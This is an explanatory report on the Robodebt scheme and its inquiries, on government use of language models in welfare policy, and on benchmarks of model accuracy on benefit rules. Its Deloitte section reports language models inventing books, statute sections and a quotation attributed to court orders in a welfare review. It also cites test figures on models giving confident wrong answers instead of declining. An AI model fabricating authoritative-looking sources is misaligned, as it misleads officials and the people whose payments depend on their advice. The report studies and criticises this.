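The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had asked for the proposal to be no longer than three pages, plus the checklist. The proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio, and other portfolios had their own. The Expenditure Review Committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks. Its members worked mainly from a "Green Brief", in which the Department of Finance summarised each spending proposal, its cost and the views of the central departments. They rarely paid much attention to the full proposals attached to the brief.

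Finance opposed the measure, according to an email McBride sent the day before the meeting, while the Prime Minister's department supported it. The talking points that DHS prepared for Morrison and Payne mentioned neither averaging nor legislation. The committee met at 4 pm on 25 March and approved the measure.

Reading the whole proposal would not have told ministers much more, because Ryman had already deleted the passage on averaging. They could still have asked how DHS would do so many reviews without changing how it assessed income. The NACC thought that officials in the other departments, especially Finance, must have understood that the savings depended on automatic averaging. This is an inference from the costings. If it is right, those officials knew how the scheme would work, but the checklist they had recorded no legal problem.

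### Was Cabinet deliberately misled?

Both inquiries concluded that Withnell meant to deceive, but they disagreed about whom. The Royal Commission found that he deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet. The NACC found that he intentionally misled DSS, through Kimber and McBride, and that this was corrupt conduct. It was not satisfied that he meant to mislead ministers about the law. By late February, Britton and Ryman might have persuaded him that DHS could average income without new legislation, in which case he would have believed the checklist entry was correct.

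The disagreement about Morrison is sharper. In passages the NACC quoted, the Royal Commission reasoned that he knew the plan relied mainly on averaging and knew DSS had advised that it needed legislation. Five weeks later he received a proposal that reversed the legal position without explanation. The Cabinet Handbook made ministers responsible for the accuracy of what they brought to Cabinet, so he should have asked what had changed. The Royal Commission concluded that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not make that obvious inquiry".

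The NACC rejected this. It reasoned that departments often disagreed about a proposal early on and settled their differences later, and that ministers treated the final version as the secretaries' assurance that their departments had done so. Morrison was not a lawyer and was dealing with dozens of proposals at once. The NACC accepted his evidence that he had seen no relevant inconsistency between the two documents, and found that he had no personal obligation to detect the error. It blamed DHS and particularly DSS for failing to warn him.

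The two inquiries also disagreed about what would have happened if Morrison had asked. The Royal Commission thought Wilson would have told him that DHS had apparently abandoned averaging. That answer might have led him to ask what had happened to the $1.2 billion. The NACC thought the question would have gone from the DSS secretary to Wilson and then to Kimber. It expected Morrison would have heard that DSS now better understood how the scheme complied with the law.

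The NACC's version depends on a finding that Kimber and McBride knew by 25 March that the scheme still used averaging and had come to accept it was lawful. But elsewhere the NACC concluded that both men were probably still unaware of the averaging in August 2015. It did not reconcile the two findings, so its prediction of what Morrison would have heard is weak. Its finding that he did not act dishonestly does not depend on that prediction. Evidence about his workload supports that finding, although much of the evidence came from Morrison himself. Still, he had more reason than other committee members to notice the change, because he had signed the earlier brief.

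### Why officials got it wrong

The NACC attributed Withnell's conduct to several failures inside DHS, including the compliance branch's "profound ignorance of social security law". It found that Golightly, Withnell, Britton and Ryman did not sufficiently understand the fortnightly income test. In January 2015, Ryman even wrote that no legislation stated how DHS should calculate a debt.

Ryman and Britton sometimes relied on the Social Security Guide, the official policy handbook, but more often on what they thought the department had always done. Officers had long averaged income as a last resort, so the two men concluded that DHS could also do so whenever a person failed to respond, without investigating first. Both inquiries accepted that they honestly believed this.

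The phrase "last resort" made this mistake easier. In April 2015, after Cabinet's approval, a DHS officer asked the department's income-test team to support the new process. He explained by email that DHS would spread each person's income evenly and already did this as a last resort. The team's director agreed, provided that people could declare their income for each fortnight and that this averaging was "the last resort". The compliance branch thought that giving people a chance to respond met that condition, and its staff recorded the director's reply as support in principle.

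Compliance staff also failed to involve DHS's lawyers properly, and the schedule left little time to reconsider the proposal. Britton learned on 25 February that it was due on 2 March, with full costings and the agreement of other departments. He called the deadline "unprecedented".

Fear was another factor. Several witnesses described Golightly as a controlling manager who bullied subordinates and produced results. The NACC found that few subordinates would disagree with her or bring her bad news. Withnell testified that her demands had exhausted him, and the NACC thought he had most likely given up "insisting on integrity in favour of a quieter life". It considered whether Golightly had told him to deceive DSS but found no documentary evidence of this, and credible witnesses described her as honest. Golightly did not give evidence to the NACC.

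The NACC believed that, with competent independent legal advice, Cabinet would very likely have either rejected the scheme or approved it only with a change in the law. Yet DSS had correctly identified the legal problem by November 2014. Most of its reasoning stayed within the two departments. Morrison received only a single statement about the need for legislation, and Cabinet did not receive that statement.

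### The checks that failed afterwards

DSS had further chances to discover what DHS was doing. In November 2015 DHS proposed extending the scheme to two more years of tax data, again stating that this needed no change to law or policy. The government announced the extension that December and expected it to save $1.3 billion over three years. According to Wilson, Kimber asked her around that time whether they should raise concerns with the minister, and she replied that the government wanted to do it.

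In February 2016 DHS supplied a note for Christian Porter, by then the Minister for Social Services, that described tax-office data as "the primary evidence rather than just a trigger" for an investigation. Kimber passed the note on, and Wilson's office returned it with minor edits. The NACC thought a careful reading should have made both Kimber and Wilson at least suspect averaging. Wilson did not remember seeing the note and said she had believed DHS's assurances until 15 January 2017. The NACC thought she had probably realised the truth much earlier.

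The Commonwealth Ombudsman was already investigating when DSS officials met its staff on 16 January 2017. According to the Royal Commission, the officials did not mention the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman asked for legal advice the following month, DSS supplied a document that combined the 2014 advice with newer advice written after the investigation had begun. The Royal Commission found that the newer advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

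The Ombudsman had the correct 2014 advice, but DSS also gave it a misleading reason to disregard that advice. DSS claimed that DHS had revised its use of averaging in 2015, that DSS had therefore stopped asking for legislation, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The Royal Commission considered this explanation false. DSS left out the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal was essentially the same.

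The NACC found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, or trying to mislead it. She could have explained that DHS had promised not to use averaging and then broken that promise, but she supported DHS's position that the scheme was lawful. The NACC cleared her colleague Catherine Halbert, whom the Royal Commission had also accused of misleading the Ombudsman. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system was operating consistently with law and policy. DHS then resumed the system, which it had paused in January.

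DHS also hired the consulting firm PwC in 2017 to help fix the scheme's operational problems. According to the Royal Commission, PwC had nearly finished its report when Campbell told a PwC employee not to deliver it, and DHS paid the rest of the fee anyway. The NACC asked PwC for records of any such instruction, but none of the eight documents PwC supplied contained one. The NACC found that Campbell had not acted corruptly over the PwC report or in the other matters the Royal Commission had referred to it.

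Legal advice inside the departments was no more effective. The Royal Commission accused Campbell of stopping work on a request for legal advice in January 2017 to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman. It also accused Annette Musolino, DHS's chief counsel, of dishonestly withholding advice that year and of overstating the case for averaging to a new secretary in 2018. The NACC cleared both women of corrupt conduct. The Commission also recommended that both departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not. The government did not receive the Solicitor-General's advice until September 2019, almost five years after DSS's lawyers first identified the problem.

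The tribunal cases that DSS's adviser had warned about in 2014 occurred, but the government did not act on the decisions against averaging. The Robodebt Royal Commission later called for a system to alert the DSS secretary to significant tribunal decisions, and for the tribunal's successor to publish important first-instance decisions on social security. Without easy access to those decisions, someone with an averaged debt was unlikely to find out that the tribunal had already rejected similar debts.

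## How do governments use language models in welfare policy work?

DSS staff use language models to help draft and review policy documents. No known public record shows that a model has designed a welfare payment or compliance rule, in Australia or elsewhere. But governments mostly list the tasks they use models for and say little about particular policies, so there could be a case the public doesn't know about.

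### The Australian plan

On 12 November 2025 Katy Gallagher, the Minister for Finance, announced an AI plan for the Australian Public Service. According to the Department of Finance's parliamentary briefing *APS AI Plan* (2026), the government funded the plan with A$225.2 million over four years. About A$166 million of this pays for GovAI, a shared platform for government agencies, and GovAI Chat, an assistant that the government wants every public servant to have.

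Many public servants were already using commercial chatbots. Middleton (2026) reported in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* that the government had tried to stop them using personal AI accounts for work but could not enforce the ban. Steven Kennedy, the head of the prime minister's department, admitted this at a meeting in August 2025. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Managing access to public generative AI tools*, restrictive policies lead staff to use such tools without their employer's knowledge, so agencies should generally allow them for less sensitive work.

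The government is still trialling GovAI Chat. The first trial had room for 5,000 people and ran from 28 April to 30 June 2026. The second began on 27 July, and the government planned for up to 20,000 people. Users can choose between Claude, ChatGPT and Mistral models, according to Sophie Wright, the product manager. GovAI suggests using the assistant for tasks such as drafting briefs, brainstorming, and finding conflicting ideas or missing criteria.

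The trial figures give the number of places, so fewer people may have taken part. The most recent user count is for the whole GovAI platform, which had more than 22,000 active users between the end of July 2025 and January 2026, according to the Department of Finance's *GovAI* (2026). That total includes people who took courses or looked up examples, and it does not show how many used a model for policy work.

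### What the welfare departments disclose

Australian agencies must publish statements about their use of AI. The Department of Social Services' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists tasks that include helping to draft policy documents and reviewing them for "clarity and compliance". The department does not explain what the documents have to comply with, which might be social security law or only its own rules for documents. Staff mainly use versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and the models on GovAI.

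DSS approves particular uses of AI and prohibits all others. It promises that a person reviews every output before anyone acts on it, and that it does not use AI in ways that "would significantly affect individuals". This last promise applies more clearly to Robodebt's debt notices than to its New Policy Proposal, which affected people only after Cabinet had approved it.

Services Australia, the former DHS, lists compliance and fraud detection, service delivery, and corporate work as its areas of AI use in its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* (October 2025). The list does not include policy. The agency does not use AI to process claims, and where AI assists with other work, people make the final decisions. It does rely heavily on automation, which need not involve a language model, and had more than 600 automated processes in October 2024, according to its *Automation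 and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025).

Language models may play a part in policy ideas at Services Australia. Robodebt began in the compliance branch of DHS, not in a policy department. Services Australia lists "workplace productivity" among its uses of AI, which could cover a compliance officer using an assistant to write up an idea for finding overpayments.

### What officials may enter

What staff may type into a model depends on how sensitive the information is. Most routine government information is OFFICIAL. More sensitive information is OFFICIAL: Sensitive, and the security classifications, starting with PROTECTED, are above that.

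The Digital Transformation Agency's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* lets staff enter OFFICIAL information into public tools such as ChatGPT if their agency allows it. It says they must not enter personal information or anything marked OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above, and must not leave final decisions on government advice to AI.

GovAI Chat runs on government-controlled systems in Australia, but its trials have had a similar limit. The Department of Finance expected the assistant to gain accreditation for PROTECTED information in the third quarter of 2026. The second trial still accepts only public and OFFICIAL information, according to GovAI.

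The guidance on public tools does not mention Cabinet papers by name, but Australian security rules require documents with the Cabinet marking to be classified at least PROTECTED. Officials therefore cannot put a New Policy Proposal with that marking into a public chatbot or the current version of GovAI Chat. DSS is testing the full version of Microsoft 365 Copilot inside its own systems, but its statement does not give the highest classification that staff may use there. Department of Finance staff may not put sensitive or classified information into Copilot in web mode, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*.

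Officials could still use models in the early stages of a policy despite these limits. An official could ask a public chatbot, in general terms, how governments use tax data to find welfare overpayments. Ryman's paper of March 2014 contained Robodebt's main features about nine months before DHS drafted a New Policy Proposal. A model that contributed to a paper like that could influence a measure long before there was a Cabinet document to protect.

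### From summaries to code

The most detailed evidence on policy work comes from *The future of Generative AI in policy work* (Hart, Dickinson and colleagues, 2025), a UNSW Canberra study based on interviews with 37 senior public servants from 22 federal, state and territory agencies between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers recruited people who knew about AI in policy work, partly through professional networks and referrals, so the study shows what officials had tried but not how common it was. It also predates the AI plan and today's much stronger models.

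The uses below run roughly from those with the least influence on a policy to those with the most.

Some agencies used models alongside manual methods to summarise large numbers of responses to public consultations, and checked that the results were similar. A summary can still shape a policy by leaving out an objection, especially if nobody senior reads the originals, and the ministers who approved Robodebt worked mainly from summaries.

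Officials told Hart and colleagues that they had used Copilot to write first drafts of policy briefs. DSS confirmed in a statement that its staff get help with policy documents, but did not say which ones. The first draft strongly influences which facts and risks the minister sees, unless a later reader notices what is missing.

**Generating options.** Some officials asked Copilot or ChatGPT for a preliminary view of an issue, including its risks and possible solutions. Others used Dragonfly Thinking's specialised software for analysing policy problems. Wright uses GovAI Chat to challenge assumptions and asks it for three to five other ways to define a problem. How officials define a problem affects which solutions they consider. DHS, for example, treated its unreviewed discrepancies as a backlog to clear, which made a faster process seem the obvious solution.

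**Estimating costs.** The Australian and New Zealand records described here contain no example of a language model costing a welfare measure. The closest example in the UNSW study is officials using AI-generated code in econometric models, which estimate how economic quantities affect one another. A mistake at this stage could be serious, because a costing contains assumptions about how a scheme will work. Robodebt's savings estimate was still based on automatic averaging after Ryman had removed it from the proposal's description.

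Some agencies had built assistants from their own policies and legislation, and officials found them particularly useful for spotting inconsistencies. The Department of Veterans' Affairs tested a similar tool with 300 staff to help them find policy and compensation rules, according to iTnews' *DVA trials ChatGPT-based tool with 300 staff*. These tools help staff understand existing rules, which is a different task from testing whether a new scheme complies with them. There is no documented case of the Department of Social Services using a model to test a proposed measure against the Social Security Act.

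Neither welfare department reports using a language model to turn legislation into code, and the UNSW study does not describe an example. This use would affect people most directly, because the code could be used to decide their cases.

### Where officials drew the line

The officials disagreed about how much these tools would change policy work. One asked Hart and colleagues, "Why improve the candle when you could use a light bulb?" Others thought the technology was overhyped. One official complained that many senior executives were pretending it would go away.

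They agreed more about what a model should not do. Most thought people had to remain responsible for ethical and moral judgements. Some pointed out that legislation often assigns a decision to a specific accountable officer, who cannot delegate it to a machine. Many also preferred to keep AI away from sensitive client data and from services that deal directly with the public. Officials in agencies that served the public were generally the most worried.

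Robodebt made some officials more cautious, although one said that most of its problems "were at a human level". That official worried that people would not take seriously their duty to question what an AI system produced.

The preference for internal uses makes sense if the main danger is a machine dealing badly with a member of the public, but it offers less protection against bad policy advice. The drafts, checklist and costing that got Robodebt through Cabinet were all internal documents, and officials could easily regard similar work today as low-risk administration.

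### New Zealand's welfare ministry

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which runs the country's main welfare payments, took a narrower approach at first. In response to an April 2024 request for its advice on using AI in reports, policy and advice, the ministry released a memo dated 22 November 2023 (*Official Information Act request*, 2024).

Staff had begun asking to use tools such as ChatGPT for work, including help with drafting memos. The memo recommended approving only two uses, personal use and "ideation", meaning outlines and prompts for thinking. It described both as low-risk because staff could do them without entering ministry information. The ideation approval did not allow staff to use a model's output in decision-making. Every other use would need a risk assessment and approval from senior leaders.

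The authors said that a model can be wrong even about how it produced its own answer. This matters particularly in welfare, where a ministry may have to explain a decision to a court, an appeal body or the Ombudsman. The authors also called generative AI and automated decision-making "inherently interconnected" and wanted safeguards for both.

The memo treats asking a language model for ideas as safer than asking it for drafts. This is reasonable for privacy but less clear for policy. An official can check a sentence about the law against the Act, but it is harder to notice that a list of options has led a department to focus on the wrong problem.

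The ministry withheld parts of the memo, including legal advice and officials' opinions. The ministry's position may also have changed since 2023. According to Digital.govt.nz, a later survey of New Zealand agencies found 167 AI uses in operation, roughly three times the earlier number. Policy was among the more common areas of use, and the social sector was one of the sectors reporting the most uses. The survey does not show whether any of these uses helped design a welfare measure.

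### Britain, the United States and Canada

Other governments have bought or built AI tools on a large scale, but their figures mostly measure access to the tools or services to the public. In two British pilots, more than 10,000 people asked an AI assistant 26,000 questions about government services, including benefits, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). A wrong answer could mislead someone about a benefit without changing the benefit's rules.

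The US federal purchasing agency, GSA (2025), announced a deal that gave agencies Google's AI tools for $0.47 per agency. Millions of federal employees have since used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under such deals, according to FedScoop. These numbers do not show how many employees use the tools to write regulations or benefit rules.

Pringle (2026) reported in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that Canada plans to spend C$1 billion on AI in federal departments and services while cutting the public service by 10 per cent by 2029. Gallagher says Australia's AI plan is not about replacing people, according to iTnews' *Gov reveals AI plan as Home Affairs pursues industry briefings*. The difference matters for policy advice because a smaller department may use the time AI saves to manage with fewer staff instead of checking drafts more carefully.

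### What governments hope to gain

The Australian government expects GovAI Chat to save time and reduce rework, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Tools*. Officials in the UNSW study hoped that models would take over dull, repetitive tasks and leave people more time for difficult problems. One argued that governments discuss the risks of new technology but neglect the risks of carrying on as before.

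Robodebt supports that argument. The officials who designed the scheme misunderstood the fortnightly income test, and a DSS lawyer complained of having only two days to advise. A tool that quickly found the relevant sections of the Act, or listed a proposal's hidden assumptions, could have helped an official who wanted to get the law right. It would have helped less if officials had asked it the wrong question, as Ryman did when he asked DHS's lawyers about online responses rather than averaging.

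The size of these benefits is still uncertain. According to the Department of Finance, the government held back $137.9 million of the roughly $166 million for GovAI and GovAI Chat, pending a business case showing that expansion would be value for money.

### Why a model's part in a policy could stay hidden

DSS was still developing its internal register of AI uses in October 2026. Cabinet papers are confidential. GovAI Chat keeps logs for audits, and users can export a conversation to show reviewers how AI influenced their thinking. But the department may have no record of an idea that an official develops in a personal ChatGPT account. One person in the UNSW study used a personal account this way for some work.

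The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. Years after Cabinet approved Robodebt, investigators used emails and successive drafts to trace how averaging was removed from the proposal. Without similar records of officials' prompts and the model's outputs, a later inquiry might be unable to tell where an idea came from.

Departments also buy advice from consultants, who may use language models themselves. The Department of Finance now requires suppliers on its panel for management advice to disclose any planned use of AI. In the best-documented Australian case involving welfare, the consulting firm Deloitte used the language model.

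## What went wrong when Deloitte used language models in a welfare report?

In July 2025 Deloitte gave the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) a report on the system that penalises jobseekers. The report cited academic works that do not exist and attributed a quotation to the Amato orders that does not appear in them. Deloitte later admitted that it had used language models to finish the report.

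Deloitte used language models to examine the penalty system's code and to finish a report advising the government about the system. As with Robodebt, people wrote the rules that the system applies, and no language model decided anyone's case.

### The system Deloitte reviewed

Most people on unemployment payments have to look for work, attend appointments or take part in training. The Targeted Compliance Framework (TCF), which began on 1 July 2018, sets the penalties for those who do not. Employment service providers report missed requirements, and a largely automated IT system applies the rules.

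Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) describes penalties that build up in steps. A person who misses a requirement can have their payment suspended, and receives a demerit point if they had no valid reason. Three demerits should lead to an interview about whether the person can meet the requirements, and five to a fuller assessment. If both the interview and the assessment find the requirements suitable, the person enters a penalty zone. There, the first failure costs a week's payment and the second two weeks'. The third ends the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and reapply.

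Between July 2023 and May 2024, DEWR found three sets of faults that had wrongly affected at least 1,326 people. Two dated from 2018, and DEWR's programmers had introduced the third while repairing one of them. In July 2024 the department's secretary paused one type of cancellation, and in September an official paused another. Brookes's *‘Failure on top of failure’* reported that the government sought independent assurance because of the IT faults and growing doubts about whether the cancellations were legal. DEWR hired Deloitte on 23 December 2024, for about A$440,000, to check whether the framework operated in line with the law and government policy.

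### What the review found

Deloitte's main criticism concerned traceability. DEWR mostly could not follow an automated penalty back through the system's rules to the legislation that authorises it. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Final Report* (2025), no document connected the legal conditions to the rules in the code. Programmers had often written changes straight into the code without checking them against the law. To explain why someone had lost a payment, staff had to reconstruct the case from the system's records.

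Deloitte compared 368 of the system's rules with its code. It rated 83 (23 per cent) as fully met, meaning that the rule had a clear basis in law or policy and the code applied it as specified. It rated 192 as partially met and 62 as not met, and found no evidence either way for the other 31. Deloitte warned that the missing documents made these ratings partly subjective.

Some penalties require the secretary, or an official with delegated power, to be satisfied of certain facts first. Deloitte found no record of anyone making these decisions, and the system appeared to make them automatically. It also found that the two faults dating from 2018 arose because the system's designers had translated the law into rules incorrectly. As in Robodebt, the rules were wrong but the software applied them as specified.

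Other evidence supports this criticism. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF*, DEWR had itself developed a change to the legislation but then failed to build it into its policies and processes. The Ombudsman concluded that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled payments under the relevant provision.

Deloitte could not give an assurance that the framework reliably followed the law and government policy, but it thought the known errors did not justify suspending all of it. It put the detected error rate below 0.01 per cent, compared with 5 to 6.5 per cent when people process data by hand.

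That comparison is weak. The 1,326 people are about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 640,000 in the system in a typical month. The rate falls below 0.01 per cent only if each person is counted again every month for nearly two years or longer, including the months in which nobody considered penalising them. The rate also excludes any errors DEWR had not detected, and there could be many in a system whose rules DEWR could not trace to the law.

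### How Deloitte used the models

Deloitte described its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom of information law. There were three uses:

- During the review, Deloitte analysed the IT system's code with a ChatGPT-based tool that DEWR licensed and hosted. DEWR had assessed this use and agreed to it.
- At the end of the review, staff gave a model a summary of the Amato case and asked it to shorten the text.
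- Staff also gave a model their draft citations and list of sources, and asked it to complete the citations and put them in the right format.

DEWR had not agreed to the second and third uses. For these, staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The corrected final report names GPT-4o as the model behind the code analysis. The letter does not identify which model made which error. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024. Both are old by the standards of late 2026, so the number of errors is weak evidence of how often current models would make similar ones.

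The Amato summary fits this report's definition of model-drafted policy because a model substantially revised this legal summary before officials received it. The rest of the text does not fit it, by Deloitte's account.

### The errors

Emails and a citation check that DEWR (2025) released show what was wrong:

- The final report cited a book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford about administrative justice and Centrelink six times, with specific page numbers. Crawford confirmed that neither this book nor another one cited under the same name exists.
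- It cited a 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams that does not exist, and gave a real article by Terry Carney, a welfare law academic, the wrong title.
- It cited sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act. The Act has no such sections.
- It attributed a speech to "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry". DEWR's checkers could find only a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes. The corrected report attributes a speech on the same date to Justice Melissa Perry.
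- It attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the Amato orders, which have no such paragraphs, and called the judge "Davis" instead of Davies. It placed a real passage from paragraph 9 at paragraph 30.
- In three places it gave Amato the citation of *CKL21 v Minister for Home Affairs*, an unrelated migration case from 2021.

After the errors became public, DEWR's staff checked every citation and marked more than 40 entries in the final report for further review. Some of these entries had only a wrong date or an outdated link, so not all of them were fabrications.

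A model asked to "complete" a citation may fill in a missing title with a plausible one that doesn't belong to a real book. Deloitte's replacement for the main Crawford book fits this explanation, since it was a chapter Crawford had written with two colleagues in a book from the same publisher and year.

The Adams article is harder to explain as a formatting mistake. Deloitte replaced it with a 2014 article by Adams about the office of Australia's information commissioner, published in a different journal, and added a second source by other authors. The sentence in the report may never have been based on a particular source, but people outside Deloitte cannot tell without the prompts and drafts.

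### Why the Amato quotation was believable

The invented passage required a decision-maker to be satisfied by evidence that a debt was owed. It added that a person's entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence". This is close to the real reason for declaring Amato's debt invalid, so it would not have surprised someone who knew the case. The paragraph numbers made it look copied from the orders.

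The invented passage also suited the report better than the real text. The orders concerned one woman's debt, but the invented passage covers any reduction in a person's entitlements, including the penalties Deloitte was reviewing. A lawyer could have cited it as authority for challenging those penalties.

The Commonwealth had conceded in Amato, so no judge in that case had decided who bears the burden. The quotation on that point, attributed to a judge, made an agreed outcome look like a ruling after argument.

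Deloitte did not explain in its letter how the passage got into the text. A model asked only to shorten a summary should not have added a quotation, but the summary staff gave it might already have contained one.

The September 2025 correction removed the invented passage but still overstated the case. It described the real passage from paragraph 9 as something the judge "stated", and a jurisdictional error (a decision outside legal power) as "found in this case". Newspapers had made a similar mistake in 2019, so this one may not have come from a language model.

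### Who checked the report

Deloitte said in its September letter that it had trained everyone on the team to check a model's output against the original sources. It said the output had been reviewed "in accordance with this training", and admitted that the review had missed some errors. But in the apology that Deloitte (2025) sent to DEWR on 14 October, chief executive Joanne Gorton accepted that staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

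DEWR had little time to check the final draft. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte twelve comments on "initial formatting issues", nine about broken links and three about page numbers. DEWR's deadline for further comments was the end of the next day. The released emails contain no other comments on the draft, although DEWR may have sent others.

The official had evidently tested the links in the footnotes, but this could not expose the invented books and articles, which had no links. Searching a library catalogue for a title would have been more useful. The date alone should have raised doubts about the migration citation, which was from 2021, because the Amato orders were from 2019.

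DEWR published the review in August. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, flagged more than a dozen non-existent references, according to the news summary *Deloitte to Repay Final Instalment Over AI Errors*. The Australian Financial Review asked DEWR and Deloitte about the references on 22 August, seven weeks after the date on the final report, and raised the Amato errors five days later.

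Because the report was published, a specialist who had no part in the review was able to find errors that Deloitte and DEWR had missed. Outside specialists do not see a confidential brief or New Policy Proposal, so they cannot find the errors in it.

DEWR's citation check was not fully reliable either. It marked one of Carney's articles as accurate in both of the review's documents, although the two listed different journals for it. The checkers knew the report contained false references and were looking for them.

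### The correction and the refund

Deloitte at first played down its mistakes. On 22 August it told DEWR that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only", and it planned to tell the press that a few titles "did not fully match" their sources. Its letter to DEWR that day did not mention AI.

The letter of 2 September did, but it also claimed that Deloitte had told DEWR what caused the errors. Six days later, in a letter that DEWR (2025) released separately, DEWR deputy secretary Tania Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had never told the department that AI was responsible. She asked Deloitte to correct the claim and repay the last instalment of its fee, $97,587.11. According to her letter, Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

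Deloitte supplied corrected documents on 26 September. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported that DEWR "quietly uploaded" the new version before a long weekend. The new version omitted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes. DEWR's web page for it, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), described "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", although Deloitte had also rewritten the Amato summary. The new methodology section disclosed the code analysis that DEWR had approved, but the note explaining the corrections did not mention AI.

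The refund was a little over a fifth of the fee. The Greens, a political party, called it "measly" in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, and wanted the government to be able to ban unethical suppliers for up to five years. By December the partner responsible for the report was leaving Deloitte, and the Department of Finance was checking the quality of the firm's work for other agencies, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a Financial Review story copied on the blog Media Dragon. DEWR officials did not rule out seeking more money.

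A later version of DEWR's web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records further corrections to the September version, made on 3 February 2026, but does not describe them.

### Did the errors affect the findings?

Deloitte maintained throughout that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. This is probably right for the main finding, on traceability. Deloitte had based that finding on interviews, departmental documents and the code, and none of the invented works was evidence about how the IT system operated. DEWR had also found serious faults before Deloitte arrived.

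Rishniw was less willing to separate the references from the rest of the report, writing that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis and recommendations. Deloitte replaced a single citation of the non-existent Crawford book with five other works, which suggests that it looked for support after writing the claim. One of the new citations dated the proceedings of a 2021 conference to 2001.

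Deloitte also relied on a faulty citation when it argued that the error rate did not justify suspending the framework, a conclusion that mattered to people's payments. Its original source for the human error rate was an accounting article with the authors' names garbled. The September version fixed the names but kept a title that does not match the article DEWR's checkers had found. It also added three papers by Raymond Panko, a researcher on spreadsheet errors. These are at best indirect evidence of how often officials wrongly penalise jobseekers.

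The same document also contains an arithmetic error. It reports 194,670 suspensions over three months as an average of 48,667 a month, which is the total divided by four instead of three. The correct average is 64,890. Nobody has shown that a model made this mistake, but it remained after Deloitte's September review.

The use of GPT-4o to analyse the code is harder to assess. The tool contributed to the work on traceability, although the final report describes much of the comparison between rules and code as manual. When Deloitte admitted that its review had missed errors, it was referring to the output of both GPT-4o and MyAssist. Academics could check the footnotes because the books and court orders were public, but they could not compare the analysis with DEWR's code. No errors in the analysis are known, but far fewer people have been able to look for them.

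The known fabrications were in footnotes, reference lists and a case summary. Nobody is known to have lost a payment because of them. The 1,326 people the department identified were harmed by the penalty system's own rules and code.

### The return of the penalties

DEWR's secretary paused further cancellations and payment reductions in March 2025 while the review was under way. On 20 October 2026, *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week. DEWR confirmed the plan and said it was putting in place "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training".

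Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the system's unfair and unlawful decisions. The standard Deloitte applied in 2025 would require DEWR to be able to trace each resumed penalty from the code to the section of the Act that authorises it.

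## How reliable are language models on social security law and policy design?

The strongest language models of late 2026 answer most test questions about benefit and health rules correctly, but they make enough errors to put false statements of the law into a policy brief. Giving a model the official text corrects many of these errors, but it does not help if the agency has misunderstood the law, as Australian agencies did for at least 17 years with a method called income apportionment.

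### Questions about benefit rules

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) contains 459 questions about SNAP, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. Policy experts checked the marking criteria, and an answer earns credit for each criterion it meets, so partly correct answers also count towards a model's score. On 12 October 2026 Claude Opus 5 ranked first with 76.9 per cent, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9 per cent. GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6 per cent, about ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

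Those models could search the web and ask the person follow-up questions. In a study published in June 2026, Vals AI measured how much each ability helped. Models that had to answer immediately from memory averaged 28.2 per cent. Web search raised the average to 32.7 per cent, follow-up questions raised it to 52.7 per cent, and both together raised it to 58.4 per cent. An official who sends a single request and uses the first draft gets no benefit from follow-up questions.

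Models did worst on local office procedures, recent changes to the law and questions that combined several rules. The last two weaknesses matter for policy work because a new welfare measure is a recent change and usually has to fit with several existing rules. Questions about overpayments and fraud had the lowest average of any category, 41.5 per cent, but there were only six of them.

The closest evidence on Australian rules comes from health. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models between July and October 2026 on 142 questions about topics such as when the government subsidises a medicine and what a doctor can bill to Medicare. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote the answer key, which nobody has independently reviewed. Models given no sources scored between 51.5 per cent (Llama 4 Maverick) and 92.7 per cent (GPT-6 Astra Pro). Questions about subsidised medicines, which most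 resemble questions about benefit entitlements, were the hardest, with an average accuracy of 56 per cent.

Most models rarely declined to answer. GPT-6 Astra Pro gave a wrong answer instead of declining 6.6 per cent of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick 47.8 per cent. Epstein uses the rate of such errors as the main measure of safety, because a person can take over when a model declines but gets no warning of a confident error.

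Neither test covers Australian social security law, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other. The table shows percentage scores for models tested on both. In Epstein's test, the models had no sources and could not ask questions, so the order of the models is more informative than the gap between the columns.

| Model | Food benefits, October 2026 (Vals AI) | Australian health rules, September–October 2026 (Epstein) |
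|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.9 | 83.2 |
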